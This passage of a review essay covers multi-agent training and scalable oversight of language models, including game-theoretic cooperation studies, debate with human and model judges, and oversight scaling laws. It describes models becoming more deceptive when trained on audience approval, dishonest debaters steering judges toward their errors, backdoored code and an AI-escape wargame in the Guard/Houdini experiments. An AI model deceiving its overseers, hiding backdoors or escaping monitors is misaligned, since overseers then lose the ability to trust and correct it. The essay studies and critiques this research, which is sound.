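A language model also has far more possible actions than Foerster's agents, which chose between two moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Its action can be a whole message, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{250}$ possible messages of 50 tokens. Training samples almost none of them. The policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy produces, so the model's behavior before this training largely determines which strategies training can find.

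Training a language model also costs more, so researchers repeat it less often. Foerster and colleagues ran naive training 50 times, while Piche and colleagues ran their main experiments eight times. Piche and colleagues also used only one output format, citing published advice that this is acceptable. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the results might differ with another format.

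### The same payoffs in different words

If players respond only to payoffs, renaming the moves should change nothing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this on four models without training them. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt asked for a move without any reasoning. The researchers then changed the prompt one step at a time. The table shows how often the first player cooperated:

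| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and states its equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaves out the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Presents the game as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also doubles each payoff and adds 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Also calls the moves Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

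Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels lowered the three larger models' cooperation by 42 to 64 percentage points. These models cooperated in at most 39% of rounds in six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, but those games also had different payoffs.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the words trigger the cooperation. The size of the drop supports this conclusion, but each figure for the neutral labels averages only a few runs, which varied widely. The labels clearly matter, but they may not fully explain the cooperation, because Qwen2.5 72B still cooperated every time under the labels Circle and Square when the researchers always took its most probable move instead of sampling.

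The researchers also measured how probable each move was at each layer of the models. With the original labels, Llama 3 8B's probability of cooperating rose to 0.95 near the end of the network, then fell to 0.39 at the last layer. The late rise disappeared when the moves were labelled Circle and Square.

The paper claims that the size of this final cut matches how often different models cooperate when they reason step by step, but its own results contradict this. Llama 3 70B ended with the highest probability of cooperating, 0.82, yet two copies of it defected in almost every round when they reasoned first. Asking the model to reason therefore changed its play even more than the new labels did. The paper correctly describes this defection as near-equilibrium play in one section but calls it full cooperation in another.

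The story around a game also affects how much models cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business setting with one in which friends share something, across three models and four games with fixed payoffs. It estimates that cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher in the friendly setting. The researchers based this estimate on cooperation rates they reconstructed from published work, and they reduced the models' estimated sensitivity by 30% to be cautious. New runs with the same prompts would be better evidence.

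Even multiplying every payoff by the same constant can change how much language models cooperate. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports substantial changes, often in opposite directions for different models, that also depended on the language of the prompt. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that rescaling had little effect on their larger models, but they changed the payoffs much less, and those models were already cooperating almost every time.

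Not every rewording changes behaviour this much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) took a public goods game, in which players decide how many tokens to contribute to a shared pot, and rewrote its rules as a story about a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens under both versions. The share of o1-mini agents that contributed little or nothing fell from 69% to 46%. The paper treats this as no significant change in core behaviour. The two models did keep the same ranking, but a drop of 23 points is not negligible.

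A model's cooperation rate before training therefore depends partly on the prompt. If the rate changes after training, an experimenter should check whether the change persists with new labels and a new story.

### Recognising a game and recognising a test

Llama 3 8B almost always defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared in a neutral task. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos infer that the model recognised a famous game rather than working out the best move. Piche and colleagues had removed the game's name and relabelled its moves to prevent such recognition.

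Memory is also an unlikely explanation for their models' defection, because the models became greedy in two less familiar games as well.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is in an experiment. The label studies can't show whether this happens, because a payoff table with moves called Circle and Square looks at least as artificial as the prisoner's dilemma. A drop in cooperation could come from the loss of the original move names or from a stronger sense that nothing real is at stake. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same payoffs into an ordinary work task, such as two assistants sharing a limited computing budget, and compare the results.

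### Failures recur more reliably than remedies

Naive training led to defection in small networks in the 1990s and again in three families of language models. Agents trained on summed rewards were easy to exploit in both settings.

Remedies have transferred less consistently. Advantage Alignment mostly worked with Qwen2.5 but failed with Olmo, and training against a deceptive prover protected language-model verifiers less well than toy verifiers. Weis and colleagues have not yet tried their varied partners on language models. Smith and colleagues describe how the contest organisers adapted Melting Pot's test design to language, but this design only detects failures and does not fix them.

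This difference makes sense because a failure requires only that a selfish or deceptive move earns more reward and that the model sometimes tries it. For a remedy to work, training must also remain stable, the settings must suit the model, and the model must produce the desired behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Any of these conditions may fail in a new model family.

### Reasoning skills from three simple games

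The best-known evidence that training in games helps with other tasks concerns reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a small poker game) and a simple negotiation game, without any mathematics problems. It then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

One model plays both sides, and the only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Moving first helps in noughts and crosses, so a single baseline would partly reward the model for which side it played. The researchers instead average the rewards separately for each role in each game, and subtract that average from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without separate baselines, the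 model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores fell.

The main comparison was with models that learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The figures are average scores on the eight sets:

| Model | Before | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
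| Octothinker 8B Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The choice of opponent also mattered. Training against random players failed, so it is unlikely that just any reward would have produced the gains. When the learner trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that one opponent, whereas self-play kept presenting new problems.

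However, the large gains all come from base models, which have had little or no training to follow instructions. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. A base model may partly be learning from the games to reason at length and finish with a clear answer, which ordinary training would also teach it. A similar pattern appears in the games themselves. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 19% of games on average and the model trained by self-play won 60%, but an instruction-trained model with no training on the games won 58%.

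The variety of games also contributed little to the reasoning scores. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3 4B's score to 43.4%, which accounts for about nine tenths of the full improvement. This makes it harder to argue that each game teaches a separate skill and that the model combines them.

To explain the transfer, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This overlap doesn't establish that the model learned these habits from the games, because splitting a problem into cases is a normal way to do mathematics.

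SPIRAL is still good evidence that reinforcement learning in a game can improve performance on very different tasks, at least for base models. But the models carried over a reasoning skill, which can help an agent cheat as well as cooperate.

### Moral rewards and nearby games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tried to train a disposition directly by fine-tuning a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The deontological reward was based on the action itself and penalised the agent for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

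The researchers then tested the agents on four other games with two players and two moves, using five training runs. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian agent also cooperated where cooperation did harm. It seems to have learned to choose the cooperative move whether or not that move still raised the total payoff.

Swapping the action labels used in training changed the agents' behaviour too. So part of what they had learned depended on particular tokens, much as the cooperation of Lekeas's untrained models depended on particular words. An agent like this could pass a test in a new game and still behave differently in a conversation where nobody labels the moves.

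*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove general moral learning. The criticism is fair, since all five games have the same form. Success in them is still a useful minimum requirement, because an agent that failed in a similar game would be unlikely to behave well in open-ended work.

A disposition can spread to related games through supervised training, so reinforcement learning may not be what makes it spread. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples from one dilemma, with choices calculated from a formula for moral preferences. In a trust game, where one player sends money and the other decides whether to return some, the model sent money 99% of the time and reciprocated 88% of the time. In an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject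 it, the model always proposed equal shares. Some of its choices were inconsistent with its stated beliefs about the other player.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that a moral disposition can also make an agent easier to exploit. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the players' payoffs, the same reward that left Piche's agents open to exploitation by greedy partners.

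Later training might also remove the disposition. Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. Selfish rewards may be able to make an agent unlearn cooperation, since Piche's models lost their initial cooperation during naive training. If a company trained an agent to cooperate in games and then to maximise sales, the second stage might undo the cooperation.

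### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models learn to win over an audience. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred.

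The researchers fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Neither version used a policy gradient, and the competing messages in training came from the same model, so this was not multi-agent reinforcement learning in the strict sense. But it puts similar pressure on the model, because the training reinforces whatever the audience prefers.

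The trained models usually won more often against their original versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. In the table, the two model columns show how often it found some before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns give the average relative change across both models and both training methods, first for the audience with biographies and then for one with only demographic details such as age and income:

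| Content | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Change, biographies | Change, demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |
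| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |

The models became more deceptive in most of these tests even though their prompts told them to stay truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In another, a sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

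Some of the headline figures are weaker than they look because the abstract combines results from different training methods or models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misleading pitches by 5.7%, and the method with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The election figures likewise combine one model's vote gain with the other model's harmful content. Only the social media figures all describe the same model and method.

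The 14.0% rise also amounts to only about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o marked the pitches three times, and in two rounds it found the same rate before and after training. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is much more convincing, because it was large in all three rounds and a smaller increase appeared with the demographic audience.

A simulated audience may reward different things from a real one. GPT-4o-mini was given only the messages, whereas real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, as El and Zou point out. The results also depended on which of the two simulated audiences was used. Populism and misleading pitches increased on average with both, but campaign disinformation and unsafe encouragement did not.

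El and Zou tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers. Three extra misleading pitches out of 1,024 are far too few for deception to explain the six-point gain.

*Moloch's Bargain* suggests that training on an audience's approval can encourage false claims, just as training on a judge's verdict can encourage bluffing. Its tests used new products, candidates and articles, but the same three tasks as training, so the results don't show whether a model that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches would also lie to its own user. Testing that would require giving the trained model unrelated work in which deception brings no advantage.

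### Beyond two players

Most of these games have two players, a fixed set of moves and a clear end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that their larger models cooperated with each other in every round, but when one of them was paired with Llama 3 8B, both sides soon defected. In a bigger group, defection could spread from one agent to others that would have cooperated among themselves.

Piche and colleagues give a real-world example. Many automated crawlers were downloading training data for language models from small code-hosting sites at the same time, and the traffic took some of the sites down. Each crawler operator gained by downloading more, but the combined load harmed everyone who used the sites, including the operators. No experimenter had listed the players or calculated their payoffs in advance. Deployed agents may also communicate in ways their developers never planned.

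## From model judges and checkable answers to people and open questions

Results from oversight experiments may also not transfer, because the experiments use stand-ins for the situation that worries safety researchers. A weak model usually replaces the human judge, and mathematics problems or programs replace work that nobody can mark. The players are only somewhat more capable than the judge, whereas future systems may be far more capable than anyone who checks them.

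### The same debates before people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed the same set of debates to people and to language models. They wrote 100 pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and quantum computers. Each topic also had a true and a false general statement. One false general statement was that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. Anyone who believes this will probably also believe the false specific statement that the United States only funded early research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, rather than the true one that it banned them.

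About half of the participants started with the false general belief, so the researchers could count both the people a debate corrected and the people it misled.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. They had no debate training and no documents that the judge lacked. Each participant answered before and after reading a single debate. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies with assigned statements.

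Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study's 507 participants were spread over five conditions, and the main debate figures match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. The low starting point also makes the gain harder to interpret, because people who learned nothing and guessed again would be right half the time. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

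Two other groups, which also read a debate alone before discussing it, strengthen the evidence. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, weighted by the sizes that the percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly above chance. The discussions afterwards added almost nothing.

The model judges took part in two ways. Some just answered the question, while others had a prompt that assigned them a general belief, which was false half the time:

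| Judge | Accuracy with no assigned belief | Accuracy with an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | – |

Only four of these changes are statistically clear: GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss in the first column, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second. The paper's title is too sweeping, since some of the models did correct their judgements.

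The comparison with people is also not quite fair to the models. Without an assigned belief, the five larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their answers. When the models were assigned a belief, the prompt told them to answer from that point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may have been following the instruction to answer from the assigned point of view. Carro and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that no experts checked their statements. One of their "true" general statements is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a specialist might well dispute.

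### People with firm opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject many people have strong feelings about, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources.

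| Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate, measured from where they started. The abstract says that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy misled them. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

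Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, these judges were correct up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models.

But this is a bad sign for using model judges to predict what people would decide, because a faithful imitation of a person should make that person's mistakes. The model judge agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of debates without personas and 66.1% with them, so the personas didn't help. For comparison, two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of debates.

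### How much the model judges matter

The finding that debate against a frozen model judge improved a proposer's mathematics still holds, because the experimenters measured the improvement with an answer key, so it doesn't depend on whether the judge resembles a person. But Carro's results undermine any claim about how people would have judged the same debates.

Generalising from one model judge to another is also risky. GPT-5.2 became more accurate after debates that seem to have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, and most of the training experiments used only one or two judges.

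When models and people have judged the same debates, debate has tended to look worse with model judges. Khan and colleagues found that people were better judges than models under every protocol they tried, so a protocol that fails with a model judge may still work with people. But results could also be too optimistic, because nobody in these human studies had trained the debaters to persuade people. A debater trained against human judges would be rewarded for exploiting the mistakes people make. A word limit that protects Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from a long-winded critic might not stop such a debater from taking advantage of, say, a person's respect for confident experts.

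### Mistakes that a debater can steer towards

According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 theory paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win in protocols that repeatedly break a claim into smaller parts. The outcome depends on how the judge does on the worst claim a debater can reach. A judge that is right about 99% of claims would rarely err on claims picked at random, but a debater who can choose among several hundred ways of splitting an argument can look for one that ends on a claim the judge gets wrong.

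The theory paper suggests juries as a partial remedy. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$$

of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time, and adding judges doesn't help.

Carro's data fit this pattern. When the researchers combined people's separate answers by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did not gain significantly from voting, and seven copies did no better than three. Letting the models discuss the case raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from several model families, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies. The mixed panels had varied personas as well as varied models, so it is unclear which of the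 two helped.

The researchers assigned every statement these debaters argued for. The theory is about a debater who is free to search for the jury's weak spots, and nobody has yet tested a jury against one.

### Why mathematics and code

Detecting judge hacking requires known answers, which are easy to get in mathematics and in code, where tests can show whether a program works. But Kenton and colleagues mainly aim to handle tasks without such answers: summarising long documents or the record of what a coding agent did, doing open-ended research, and weighing one value against another.

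Mathematics leaves out much of what makes tasks such as summarization and research hard. A contest problem fits on a page and has one right answer, and a critic can often refute a solution by pointing to one wrong step. Kenton's judge also ruled only on the final answer. A summary may mislead through what it omits even if every sentence is true, and research can be sloppy without any single line showing it.

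The Matthews coefficient compares verdicts with the truth, so it can't be used for value judgements when people disagree about the right trade-off and there is no agreed answer to compare with. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics for this reason, and say that studying them would require other measures, such as bias and fairness.

Applying a result from mathematics to open tasks assumes that the judge makes similar kinds of mistake on them and that a critic can expose those mistakes about as easily, which nobody has shown. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes its tests on checkable tasks as a "narrower prerequisite". A failure in mathematics is more informative than a success, because a protocol that fails on a contest problem is unlikely to work on a research report.

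### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, in which experts check what a weaker supervisor achieved with a model, can be used for some tasks that have no answer key. For example, people with no medical training might use a model to answer medical questions without help from doctors, who would then mark the answers. If the answers are as good as the doctors' own, the non-experts' way of using the model has worked. Kenton and colleagues trace the idea to Cotra in 2021 and its formal version to Bowman and colleagues in 2022.

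Carro and colleagues add that the non-experts should end up with justified confidence in the result. Their participants' confidence was somewhat justified, since those who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

The debates about hidden stories are a cheap version of sandwiching, in which anyone who has read the story counts as an expert. A full version can cover work that only a specialist can assess, such as a legal opinion or a literature review. But specialists are expensive and sometimes wrong, and they may disagree on questions of value.

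The method assumes that whatever lets non-experts match experts today will still work once no expert can check the result. Carro and colleagues point out that today's models differ in important ways from those the method is meant to prepare for. A model whose medical errors a doctor can spot may fail differently from one with more medical knowledge than any doctor.

### Synthetic problems

In 2026, researchers proposed a third approach called synthetic scalable oversight. It replaces real questions with randomly generated maps of questions, which can be arbitrarily large, and trains tiny networks inside these maps instead of language models.

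The first version imitates formal mathematics, which software can check. Each point on the map is a statement that some theorem is true or that it is false. Links between points show how much a proof of one statement would help prove another. The agents see only part of the map. They can try to prove a statement, conjecture a new one, estimate whether one is true, or publish what they find. The map determines whether each attempt succeeds, so no one writes actual mathematics.

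The networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters, so dozens of training runs take only minutes. This made it possible to search about 4,000 rules for rewarding the agents. Under the best rule, the agents proved the target theorems faster than under three hand-written rules: a shared reward for each target, a prediction market, and a reward for proving anything.

All this depends on the maps resembling real mathematics. Libraries of formal proofs can guide the maps' design, but those libraries leave out useless theorems and duplicate proofs. If a map had no useless theorems, rewarding agents for proving any theorem would look sensible. The researchers haven't yet tested whether agents trained on a map can direct real language models.

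The only model of debate so far is a sketch, and it has a more basic limitation. It defines the truth as whatever the judge would conclude after hearing every possible argument, so a debater can win wrongly only by keeping arguments from the judge. If the judge has a bias that no argument would remove, the model counts the biased verdict as correct and can't detect the errors that worry Voudouris, Witte and Akata.

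### Extrapolating to a larger gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will fare as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model trying to defeat oversight, called the Houdini. After matching up to 14 models in both roles, they gave each model an Elo rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$. The Guard's chance of winning is

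$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted a straight line that may flatten at either end. A model below some level can't play the game at all, and above some level extra ability stops helping, as in noughts and crosses.

When the overseer is much weaker than the model it oversees, it can be better to proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

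In an invented example, game ratings in both roles rise one point for each point of general rating, and a Guard's game rating is 300 points higher than that of a Houdini with the same general rating. If the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's, its game rating is 100 points higher, and the Guard wins 36% of the time. Adding one intermediate model creates two stages, each with a 200-point gap in general rating, and the Guard's game rating is 100 points higher in both. The Guard wins each stage 64% of the time and both stages 41% of the time. The chance of winning every stage falls to 38% with three stages and 33% with four, because each extra stage is another chance to fail.

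Using the curves they had fitted, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap, with the best number of stages:

| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden behaviour added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI escaping in a story that a model narrates | 9.4% |

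Debate's estimate of 51.7% is far higher than the others, but it means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate, because a coin toss would be right half the time.

There are several reasons to distrust all four numbers. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. The strongest was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o. The extrapolation also assumes the lines never flatten, although under the researchers' own theory they eventually would.

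The backdoor game shows how this could go wrong. Stronger models did better as Houdinis because more of their backdoors worked, but the working backdoors were no harder to detect. Once nearly all of a model's backdoors work, it has little room left to improve this way, and a straight-line extrapolation will overstate the danger. The extrapolation could also understate the danger if later models learn to hide their backdoors better.

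Using a single general rating is another weakness. Arena votes partly reflect people's stylistic preferences. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, so a model could be far ahead of its overseer on one part of a task and behind on another.

Finally, the Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues say that models trained to deceive would be more realistic. They also acknowledge that errors at one stage may affect the next. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage leaves this out. It also assumes that a model that loses the game can be trusted as the next Guard, even though catching its backdoor in one program doesn't make the model honest.

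The general pattern is more believable than the exact percentages. As models' general ability rose, they became better judges in the debate game but not better debaters, and they improved more slowly at finding backdoors than at writing them. Engels and colleagues conclude that in a good oversight game, ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

### When the judge really is a model

Much of this would matter less if developers used each generation of models to judge the training of the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect they may. A weak model would then be the actual judge rather than a stand-in for one. A modest gap in ability could also be realistic, because successive generations may differ by about as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the model it judged.

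If so, the experiments with model judges are direct evidence about how such training would go, and Carro's results are a warning about the real system. Since debate helped some models and harmed others, a developer would have to test the specific judge it planned to use. It could also use judges from several model families, which would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

People would still have to decide whether to trust the first judge, and a mistake it rewards could pass to the model it trains, which becomes the next judge. Engels's stages describe this kind of chain, in which many small gaps add up to a large one. The reply also doesn't address the choice of tasks. An earlier model judging open-ended research lacks an answer key, just as a person does, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that a model's approval of an answer may be weak evidence that the answer is right.
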